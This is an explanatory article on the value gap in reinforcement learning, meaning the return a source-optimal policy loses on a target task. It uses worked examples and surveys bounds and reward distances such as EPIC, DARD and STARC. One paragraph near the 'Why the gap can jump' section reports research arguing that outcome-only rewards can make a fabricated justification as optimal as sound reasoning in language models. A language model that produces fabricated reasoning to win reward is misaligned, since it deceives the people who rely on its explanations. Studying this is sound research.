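# The value gap: how much a policy that is optimal for one task loses on another

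## The value gap and the two quantities it is confused with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to act. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation it can meet. Engineers often train a policy on one task, the source task, and then run it on a similar one, the target task. For instance, they may train a robot controller in a simulator and then use it to move a real arm. The best policy for the source task may not be the best for the target task. The value gap is the reward that the best policy for the target task obtains there minus the reward that the best policy for the source task obtains on that same target task.

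People often confuse the value gap with two other differences between the same pair of tasks. The same-policy difference is the drop in return when the policy that is optimal for the source task is used on the target task instead of the source. The optimal-value difference is the drop from the best return any policy could achieve on the source task to the best achievable on the target. Both differences can be positive or negative, whereas the value gap is never negative.

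### Tasks, policies and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor, and dynamics that give the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that nothing before the present state affects what comes next. Two tasks can differ in their rewards (a reward shift), their dynamics (a dynamics shift) or both. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a reward shift, in which the prices of a production line's goods move while the line itself hardly changes. A simulator with the wrong friction produces a dynamics shift.

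The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later rewards given less weight. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in nearly every result on the subject. The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy in every state. A task with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy and may have several.

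A policy's return can also be calculated from the rewards and the policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a factor of 1 − γ in the definition of occupancy so that the shares add up to 1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) leaves the factor out, so the return is occupancy times reward, summed over all entries. With the factor included, that sum must be divided by 1 − γ. Under either convention, occupancy depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the rewards. A reward shift therefore leaves a fixed policy's occupancy unchanged, while a dynamics shift can change it, so the two shifts need different mathematics.

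### Four values, three differences

Take a task with a single state, two actions A and B, and γ = 0.9. The source task pays 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B at each step; the target pays 0.7 and 0.9. Always choosing A is optimal in the source, where it earns 10 and always choosing B earns 8. In the target, always A earns 7 and always B earns 9. Write Vₛ(π) for the value of a policy π in the source task and Vₜ(π) for its value in the target, and let πₛ and πₜ be the optimal policies of the two tasks. Then:

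- value gap: Vₜ(πₜ) − Vₜ(πₛ) = 9 − 7 = 2
- same-policy difference: Vₛ(πₛ) − Vₜ(πₛ) = 10 − 7 = 3
- optimal-value difference: Vₛ(πₛ) − Vₜ(πₜ) = 10 − 9 = 1

The same-policy difference measures how far the operator's return will drop on the day of the switch. The optimal-value difference measures how much lower the best achievable return is on the target than on the source. The value gap measures how much return retraining could recover. Of the 3 units that the operator loses, retraining would recover 2. The other 1 cannot be recovered, because the best achievable return is 1 unit lower on the target. In general, the value gap equals the same-policy difference minus the optimal-value difference, because the source value (10 here) appears in both and cancels.

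With the source unchanged, other payments in the target pull the three quantities much further apart.

| Target pays for A | Target pays for B | Same-policy difference | Optimal-value difference | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the target task halves every reward, the policy's return also halves, but always choosing A is still the best policy. Judging by return alone, one would wrongly conclude that the policy had transferred badly. If the target rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, the old policy's return is unchanged, but it misses a third of the available return. If they are 0.0 and 1.0, the best possible return is the same in both tasks, but the old policy earns nothing on the target.

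The halved payments illustrate why Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer*, chose a distance based on policies. They wanted to sort old tasks into groups that could share one policy, so they measured how well one task's optimal policy does in another. They point out that tasks with very different values can have the same optimal policy. They also claim that tasks with similar values will have similar policies, but this doesn't follow. In the table's last row, the best achievable value is 10 in both tasks, yet the optimal policies are opposites. The inference requires the tasks to agree on the value of each action as well as on the value of the best one.

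Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, bound the optimal-value difference for an agent that meets one task after another, and they note that the two values they compare belong to two different policies. Their agent never runs an old policy. It uses the bound to cap the possible value of an untried action in the new task, so it can explore less than it would under the default cap of 1/(1 − γ). Such a bound guarantees much less about a transferred policy. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use one distance between tasks to bound both the optimal-value difference and the value gap. They prove that the optimal-value difference is at most that distance, and that the value gap of a source-optimal policy is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest such distance between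 matched states, a factor of 20 at γ = 0.9.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Tao and colleagues call the value gap "transfer regret", and many others call it regret. In robotics, *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) uses "reality gap" for the difference in performance between simulation and the real device, which is the same-policy difference. The generalisation gap, average return on training tasks minus average return on unseen ones, also compares a policy's results on different tasks. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) use "sim-to-real gap" in their introduction for the mismatch in dynamics, but later define it formally as the value gap.

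In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) train a robot's policy on a sample of simulators with randomly varied physics and distinguish two quantities. Their "optimality gap" is the best expected return over the whole range of simulators minus the trained policy's expected return over that range, so it resembles the value gap. Their "simulation optimization bias" compares two optimal scores. It is the best score achievable on a finite sample of simulators, averaged over samples, minus the best achievable over the whole range. This bias cannot be negative, because the best policy for a sample scores at least as high on that sample as the policy that is best over the whole range. They also show that, on average, the optimality gap estimated from a sample exceeds the true one by exactly this amount.

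### The three-term identity

Most proofs about the value gap start from a different decomposition. Take the gap, then add and subtract the source values of both policies:

Vₜ(πₜ) − Vₜ(πₛ) = [Vₜ(πₜ) − Vₛ(πₜ)] + [Vₛ(πₜ) − Vₛ(πₛ)] + [Vₛ(πₛ) − Vₜ(πₛ)]

In the example this reads 2 = (9 − 8) + (8 − 10) + (10 − 7) = 1 − 2 + 3. The target-optimal policy, always B, gains 1 by moving from source to target. It falls 2 short of always A in the source. Always A loses 3 by moving. (The optimal-value difference is also 1 here, by coincidence: it is 10 − 9, whereas the 1 in the identity is 9 − 8.)

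The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy beats πₛ in the source task. Deleting it cannot lower the total, so the other two brackets add up to an upper bound on the value gap. In the example, this bound is 4. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this step. Each remaining bracket compares the value of one fixed policy in the two tasks. The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much that value can change between tasks, so the value gap is at most twice that limit. No policy's value in the example changes by more than 3, so the lemma guarantees a gap of at most 6, and the true gap is 2.

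The deleted term is the margin by which the old policy beat its rival in the source task. The old policy loses nothing in the target task unless the rival gains more than this margin relative to it. Suppose the target had paid 0.9 for A and 0.85 for B. The value of always B would rise by 0.5 and that of always A would fall by 1, a swing of 1.5 against a margin of 2. Always A would stay optimal, with 9 against 8.5, and the gap would be zero. A bound built only from the size of the changes would still allow a gap of 2. Such bounds are loosest when the source policy won by a large margin.

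When the margin is zero, the value gap depends on the two tasks and on which optimal policy the training happened to find. If the source gave a reward of 1.0 for both actions, always choosing A and always choosing B would both be optimal there, but in the original target one of them loses 2 and the other loses nothing.

Trained policies are also seldom exactly optimal. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that any policy's loss in the target is at most the size of the optimal-value difference, plus the policy's loss in the source, plus the size of its same-policy difference. The loss in the source is zero for a source-optimal policy but not for a half-trained one, so an experimenter who measures only the loss in the target cannot tell poor training from poor transfer. Skalse and colleagues raise the same problem with judging a learned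 reward function by training a policy on it, since a bad result may come from the reward or from the optimiser.

Because the value gap compares two policies in the same task, it has an exact formula that the same-policy difference lacks, called the performance difference lemma. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002). The shortfall in a state is the optimal value minus the value of taking the old policy's action once and then acting optimally. The value gap is the average shortfall over the states that the old policy visits in the target, weighted by its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. In the example, where γ = 0.9, choosing A once and B from then on earns 0.7 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.8, which is 0.2 below the optimum of 9. The old policy makes this mistake at every step, so the value gap is 0.2/0.1 = 2. A mistake adds ten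 times its size to the gap if the old policy repeats it forever, but nothing if it occurs only in a state that the policy never reaches in the target.

### Worst state or average start

A policy has only one value in a single-state task, but in a larger task each state has its own value gap, and authors differ on how to summarize these gaps. Tao and colleagues bound the gap in the worst state. Skalse and colleagues average returns over a distribution of starting states. Fickinger and colleagues start every episode from one fixed state and sum undiscounted rewards over a set number of steps.

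Choosing between the worst-state gap and the average gap can change the figure by orders of magnitude. Suppose a task has a hundred equally likely starting states, and the old policy loses 9 from one of them and nothing from the rest. The worst-state gap is 9 and the average gap is 0.09. A bound on the worst-state gap also bounds every average, but a policy with a small average gap can still lose a lot from some states. The worst-state gap can overstate the typical loss, since it may come from a state that the agent hardly ever enters.

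Theorists mostly bound the value gap at the worst state, while experimenters mostly measure an average gap, because they run episodes from sampled starting states. When a measured gap is far below a bound, this is partly because the two are different quantities. Tao and colleagues could test their worst-state bound directly only because their random tasks, with 20 states and 5 actions, were small enough to compute every value.

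### Comparing gaps across tasks

A raw gap of 2 means little on its own because it depends on the reward scale and the discount factor γ. Multiplying every reward in the example by 100 raises the gap from 2 to 200 without changing any decision. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 instead raises the gap from 2 to 20, even though the loss per step is still 0.2. Comparing gaps between tasks therefore requires normalizing them first.

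Dividing the gap by the optimal value gives a loss that changes when a constant is added to every reward. In the example, the loss is 2/9, or 22%. If every reward in the target rises by 100, whichever action is taken, the two policies earn 1,007 and 1,009. The gap is still 2, but the loss falls to 0.2%. The overall size of the reward function is a poor divisor for the same reason. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states a bound on regret that scales with this size, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the rewards. Adding 100 to both rewards in the example raises the size from about 1.1 to about 143. Skalse and colleagues object that the size of the rewards can grow without limit while the differences in value between policies shrink towards zero.

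They divide instead by the range of achievable returns, the best policy's return minus the worst policy's. Neither rescaling the rewards nor adding a constant to them affects the result. It also changes the verdict on the example. The range in the target is 9 − 7 = 2, so the normalised gap is 1, the highest possible: always A is the worst policy there is, which neither the raw 2 nor the 22% reveals. (If every policy earns the same, the range is zero and so is the gap.)

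The range also has a weakness, because it depends on how bad the worst policy is. Suppose the target task has a third action with a reward of −100 per step, which neither policy takes. The worst return becomes −1,000, the range becomes 1,009, and the normalised gap falls from 1 to 0.002, although the two policies and their returns are unchanged. In a task where a robot can wreck itself, nearly any transferred policy will look good on this scale. A normalised gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the best and worst returns are reported with it.

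## When only the reward changes

Suppose that the source and target tasks differ only in their rewards, and let δ be the largest change in the reward for any action in any state. Barreto and colleagues prove, in a lemma in the supplement to their paper, that the value gap is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). In the single-state example, the rewards for A and B are 1.0 and 0.8 in the source task and 0.7 and 0.9 in the target task, and γ is 0.9. The largest change is 0.3, so the bound is 6, while the true gap is 2.

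### Deriving the bound

The value gap equals the same-policy difference minus the optimal-value difference, and the proof shows that neither difference exceeds δ/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

To bound the same-policy difference, we can write the value of a state as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The old policy takes the same action in both tasks and, because the dynamics are the same, reaches the same next states with the same probabilities. The immediate rewards differ by at most δ, and the values of each next state differ by at most D, the largest same-policy difference in any state. So D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). In the example, D ≤ 0.3 + 0.9D, so D is at most 3.

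The optimal-value difference is harder to bound because the two optimal policies may choose different actions, so their rewards no longer pair up step by step. If no number in a list changes by more than x, the largest number doesn't change by more than x either. An optimal value is the largest number in such a list, which has one entry per action: the action's reward plus γ times the optimal value of whatever follows. Let E be the largest optimal-value difference in any state. Each entry changes by at most δ + γE, so the maximum does too. Hence E ≤ δ + γE, which gives E ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

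Adding the two limits gives 2δ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the old policy's rewards can fall by δ while another policy's rise by δ. The factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because both changes can recur at every step.

Barreto and colleagues state the lemma for action values, where an action's value is that of taking it once and following the policy afterwards. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) has the same bound for state values and uses it to show that a policy computed from slightly perturbed rewards is still nearly optimal for the original ones. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee for combining several old policies on any new reward function. With a single old policy and exact values, this guarantee reduces to 2δ/(1 − γ).

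If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound is a fraction 2δ of that maximum, whatever the discount factor. If δ is 0.3, the bound guarantees only that the old policy loses no more than 60% of the maximum. If δ is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least as large as the maximum, so it places no further limit on the loss.

### What the bound leaves out

Occupancies make it easier to see why the bound is three times too large in the example. Let dₛ and dₜ be the occupancies of the source-optimal and target-optimal policies, without the factor of 1 − γ, so that each adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A reward shift leaves both occupancies unchanged, so the value gap is

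Σ (dₜ − dₛ) · rₛ + Σ (dₜ − dₛ) · (rₜ − rₛ)

The sum on the left is the target-optimal policy's shortfall in the source task, which is −2 in the example. The sum on the right is the effect of the reward change. A's reward falls by 0.3 and B's rises by 0.1, while dₛ is 10 on A and 0 on B, and dₜ is 0 on A and 10 on B, so the effect is 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4. Adding the two sums gives the true gap, −2 + 4 = 2.

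*Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, goes from this exact expression to a worst-case bound. It replaces every reward change with the largest one and multiplies by the summed absolute difference between the two occupancies. That difference is at most 2/(1 − γ), or 20 in the example, and 20 × 0.3 = 6. (The paper itself treats episodes of H undiscounted steps, for which the corresponding figure is 2Hδ.)

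| What one must know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest reward change | 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 | 6 |
| The reward changes on the actions each policy takes | 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 | 4 |
| Those changes, and both policies' returns in the source | 4 − 2 | 2 |

The tighter figures are less practical because they require the optimal policy for the target task, and anyone who has that policy can run it directly. The loose bound requires only δ and γ.

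The bound also doesn't account for overlap between the two policies. If they took the same actions in the same states for 90% of their discounted time, the summed difference between their occupancies would be 2 instead of 20, and the bound would fall from 6 to 0.6. In many real tasks, the policies overlap like this or the agent can collect rewards only occasionally. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crosses four rooms to a goal worth 1 and can pick up 12 objects on the way, each at most once per episode. Each object is worth between −1 and 1 depending on the task, so its reward can differ by 2 between tasks. With their γ of 0.95, the bound is 80, but every return in this environment lies between −12 and 13, so no gap can exceed 25. The bound is too high because it includes a reward difference of 2 at every step, when the agent can encounter such a difference at most 12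 times per episode.

### When the gap reaches the bound

The bound cannot be tightened using δ and γ alone, because some pairs of tasks reach it exactly. Suppose the source gives a reward of 0.7 for both actions, and the target gives 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B. Again δ is 0.3 and the bound is 6. Both actions are optimal in the source, so training may well produce a policy that always chooses A. That policy has a value of 4 in the target, where always choosing B has a value of 10, so the gap is 6. If training had produced a policy that always chooses B, the gap would have been zero.

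The tie simplifies the arithmetic but isn't essential. If the source task gives a reward of 0.71 for A and 0.70 for B, always choosing A is the only optimal policy, and the gap is still 6, against a bound of 6.2. The gap comes this close to the bound only if the two policies have no actions in common, their rewards move in opposite directions by nearly the full δ at every step, and the old policy has almost no advantage over the new one in the source task.

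Ties matter in practice when one party sets the rewards and another responds to them. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who places decoys in a computer network to mislead an attacker. In one grid-world example, the attacker can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the defender can add a bonus of 1 on the way to the lesser goal. Both routes are then worth 3 to the attacker. The defender gets a reward of 1 if the attacker passes the bonus and 0 otherwise, so the defender's reward depends entirely on how the attacker breaks the tie. In the terms used here, the attacker's reward is the source, the defender's is the target, and the gap is either 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues recommend avoiding the tie. With a slightly larger budget, the defender could place a bonus of 1.1, making the attacker prefer that route by 0.1. The defender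 can't always avoid a tie. In a second grid, two routes pass both the bonus and the same goal, so no choice of bonus makes either route the unique best.

### When the gap is zero

If the old policy's lead in the source is large enough, the value gap is zero. *Beyond Imitation* shows that if one policy beats another by m under one reward function, its lead is at least m − 2Hδ under a reward function that differs by at most δ. The discounted version replaces H with 1/(1 − γ). So the old policy remains optimal in the target if it beats every other deterministic policy in the source by more than 2δ/(1 − γ). In the example, always A leads always B by 2, so it stays optimal after any reward changes smaller than 0.1. This threshold is exact, because lowering A's reward by more than 0.1 and raising B's by the same amount makes always B better.

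Checking this condition directly is impractical in larger tasks, since a task with 20 states and 5 actions already has 5²⁰ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion. A more practical condition uses the action gap, which is the value of the best action in a state minus the value of the second best, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Computing it in the same task requires only 100 action values. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that if the action gap is at least ι in every state, any reward change smaller than ι(1 − γ)/2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Such a change moves each optimal action value by less than ι/2, so the gap shrinks by less than ι and the best action in each state remains the best.

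This condition is convenient, but it can be much too strict. In the source task, choosing A is worth 10, and choosing B once before returning to A is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The action gap is 0.2, so the condition guarantees safety only for changes below 0.01, a tenth of the true threshold. The factor of ten arises because the agent makes the same choice again at every step, so both action values include the same future rewards. If the agent instead chose once between a corridor that gives a reward of 1.0 per step forever and one that gives 0.8, the action gap would be 2 and the condition would give the exact threshold of 0.1.

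Tasks with many states usually have at least some with a small action gap, where the best two actions are almost equally good. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies optimal policies as maps of regions, each with its own best action. A small perturbation can change the best action only in states with a small action gap, and these tend to lie near the borders between regions. For example, a slight change in energy prices might raise the best temperature for a thermostat to switch on from 19 degrees to 19.1. The old policy then errs only between those temperatures, where the two actions are almost equally good, so it loses very little.

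Adding small random noise to the rewards before training is a standard way to remove exact ties, but it guarantees almost no safety margin. The 2022 paper on constrained tasks includes a lemma, credited to Li and colleagues, for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and some maximum. With 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and noise of up to 0.01, the lemma guarantees an action gap of about 0.00000007 with 90% probability.

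### Why the gap can jump

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) divides the space of possible reward functions into flat-sided regions, each with its own optimal policy. The trained policy changes only when the source reward crosses from one region into another, and the new policy may behave quite differently.

Suppose the target rewards are fixed at 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, and the source reward for B is 0.70. If the source reward for A is 0.69, training produces a policy that always chooses B, and the gap is zero. If the source reward for A rises by 0.02, to 0.71, training produces a policy that always chooses A, and the gap is 6.

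Changing the target reward never makes the gap jump. The old policy is then fixed, and both its return and the best achievable return vary smoothly with the target rewards. Suppose the source pays 0.71 for A and 0.70 for B, and the target starts with the same rewards but drifts steadily to 0.4 and 1.0. The gap stays at zero until B overtakes A, then grows steadily to 6. An engineer who adjusts a training reward can therefore see a sudden change in performance on the target, while an operator whose target drifts will see the gap open gradually. The bound applies on both sides of the border, so jumps are small when the source and target rewards are close.

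Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that optimal action values change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward change, but that an arbitrarily small reward change can switch the optimal policy wherever two actions tie for best. Xu argues that this explains some abrupt changes in language models. If a model earns reward only for a correct final answer, sound reasoning and a fabricated justification can tie, and a slight bonus or penalty for something else then determines which is optimal.

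Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a training bonus for choosing actions at random, removes the jumps. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the last example, the policy chooses A about 47% of the time when A's reward in the source is 0.69, and about 53% when it is 0.71. The loss in the target then rises only from 2.85 to 3.15, instead of from 0 to 6, so regularisation increases the loss at 0.69 and reduces it at 0.71.

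Training less thoroughly on the source reward can raise the return on the target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small grids, trees and random environments. They blended pairs of reward functions into training rewards at various distances from the true one, then optimised each blend with increasing thoroughness. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose at first and later fell, so the fully optimised policy had a larger value gap than a less optimised one. They also derived a rule that stops training before the true return can fall, given a limit on how far the two rewards differ. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to work for every reward function within that limit.

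### Reward changes in states nobody visits

A reward change counts only where at least one of the two policies goes. Give the example a third action C that pays 0 in the source and −100 in the target. Now δ is 100 and the bound is 2,000, but neither policy ever chooses C, so the gap is still 2. (Other large changes, such as adding 100 to every reward, cost nothing because they never alter which policy is optimal.)

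A higher reward in a state the old policy never visits can create a large gap. Suppose C's reward is 0.5 in the source and 5 in the target. The old policy still never chooses C and earns 7, while the target-optimal policy always chooses it and earns 50, so the gap is 43. An operator who watched only the rewards the old policy collects would see A's reward fall from 1.0 to 0.7 but would miss the increase in C's. If the rewards the old policy collects stay the same and no other reward rises, the old policy remains optimal and the gap is zero.

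This matters most when the source reward is an estimate of the target reward, learned from data. The bound needs the largest error, but tests on data usually report the average error. Suppose that the true rewards are 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and that the learned reward is right about A and B but puts C at 1.5. The policy trained on the learned reward always chooses C and earns nothing, while always choosing B would earn 9, so the gap is 9. But if C makes up one in a thousand of the test examples, the average error is 0.0015, and putting that into the formula would suggest a gap of at most 0.03. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to a change in which states and actions the agent visits once it optimises the learned reward. They prove that a sufficiently low average error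 does guarantee a small gap, but how low it must be depends on the data. In this example, the rarer C is among the test examples, the lower the average error at which the policy can still lose 9.

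## Distances between reward functions

The bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) depends on the largest change in any single reward, which often predicts the value gap poorly. Some changes alter nearly every reward but leave the optimal policy unchanged. Several researchers have therefore built distances that ignore these changes.

### Scaling and shaping

In a world with two states, X and Y, and γ = 0.9, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step in X and 2 in Y, and moving gives 0. The optimal policy moves to Y and stays there, which has a value of 20 from Y and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from X.

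Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the value gap is zero. But if that number is 100, δ is 198 and the bound is 3,960.

Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Engineers use it to speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a goal. The table shows the effect of setting Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of changing only the reward for staying in X.

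| Transition | Original | Shaped | One reward changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X to Y | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Y to Y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Largest change (δ) | | 10 | 2 |
| Value gap from X | | 0 | 12 |

Shaping is harmless because, after discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Over an endless run, only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy is worth 10 less from Y and the same as before from X, so the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential. In the last column, δ is only 2, but staying in X is now worth 30, while the old policy still earns 18.

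*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with proving that potential shaping is the only addition to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics and for all original rewards. The plain difference between two reward functions can also understate how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is very close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

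### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave and colleagues, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It starts by putting both reward functions into a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts γ times the overall average. Adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward changes the reward and these averages by amounts that cancel.

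With uniform distributions, the average original reward is 0.5 for leaving X, 1 for leaving Y and 0.75 overall. The reward for going from X to Y becomes 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.675 = −0.275. In the shaped version, the averages are 5, −4.5 and 0.25, and the reward for the same transition also becomes 9 − 4.05 − 5 − 0.225 = −0.275.

| Transition | Original and shaped, in standard form | One reward changed, in standard form |
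|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0.275 | 1.725 |
| X to Y | −0.275 | −1.725 |
| Y to Y | 1.225 | 0.775 |
| Y to X | −1.225 | −0.775 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Positive scaling does not change the correlation, so no separate normalisation is needed. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the example, the distance between the original and the shaped rewards is 0. The original rewards and those in the last column have a correlation of 0.60 and a distance of 0.45.

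Gleave and colleagues prove that the value gap is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the size of the target reward function. K measures coverage. K times a transition's probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies uses, no finite K exists and the bound fails. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. With the four possible transitions equally likely, K is 4 and the bound for the last column exceeds 500, while the true gap from X is 12.

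EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so the same distance can bound the gap in untested environments. In one of the paper's gridworlds, two reward functions have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a detour away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, but comparing trained policies in the version without slipping would show no difference.

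Gleave and colleagues also tested learned rewards in a simulated maze. Two of them, at distances of 0.03 and 0.06 from the true reward, produced policies with returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.40 and 0.89, led to returns of −27 and −31. The closer pair also did better than the distant pair in a second maze with the wall moved. But a reward function designed to fool the method, which was correct except for a large reward at a remote spot, had a distance of 0.017 when the coverage came from random movement. Training on it gave a return of −30. Mixing random and expert movement raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture reached the remote spot more often.

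### DARD

EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. A hand-written reward function may give sensible values there, but a learned one has seen no such data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps EPIC's correlation step but changes the standard form to

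R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where a model of the dynamics supplies S′ as a state that can follow s, and S″ as one that can follow s′. The first two averages now use only possible transitions. The last one can still pair two states with no direct route between them, but these are usually close together. Shaping still cancels.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on a reward function learned by regression did as well as those trained on the shaped true reward. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, nearly that of unrelated rewards, but its DARD distance was 0.03. In a test with a simulated arm, a reward learned from preferences led to a return of 33, and one learned by regression led to 82. By EPIC distance, the reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward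 (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050), but the difference was too small to indicate such a large loss in return. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates.

The DARD paper proves no bound on regret, and Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect the DARD distance. In their example, the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two reward functions are both zero on the cycle and differ only on transitions that never occur. Every policy earns zero under both, but the distance between them is positive.

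### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances, to ignore one more harmless change to the reward. When a reward depends on the next state, only its average over the possible next states affects a policy's value. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Rewards for impossible transitions have no effect. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution.

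One version fixes any policy π, such as choosing at random, and replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of π under the reward in question and S′ follows the real dynamics. The result is how much better action a is than π's usual behaviour in s. One then divides each function by its own size, which removes scaling, and takes an ordinary distance between the two. In the world of X and Y, with π choosing at random, V is 7.25 in X and 7.75 in Y. Moving from X to Y then gives 0 − 7.25 + 0.9 × 7.75 = −0.275, the same number as in EPIC's standard form. The two methods agree here because a random agent is equally likely to go to either state, as EPIC assumes, and the rewards don't depend on the action.

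For every STARC distance d, the value gap is at most U · d times the range of achievable returns in the target task. The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen version of the distance. The theorem shows that U exists but does not give its value. The proof applies the three-term identity argument to standardised rewards, and undoing the normalisation introduces the range into the bound. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the lemmas behind the proof.

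The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For some constant L above zero, there are always two policies such that the first is at least as good as the second under the source reward, but worse under the target reward by at least L · d times the target's range. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss. But the worst case covers all pairs of policies, while the value gap concerns only the two optimal ones. If the reward for staying in X rises from 1 to 1.1, the STARC distance becomes positive because the ranking of some inferior policies changes, but the optimal policy stays the same and the value gap is zero.

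### Why EPIC has one guarantee and lacks the other

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no upper bound of this kind under any dynamics. They also prove a more general version of EPIC's theorem. The two results are consistent because EPIC's theorem multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, which can be very large even when the range of returns in STARC's theorem is small.

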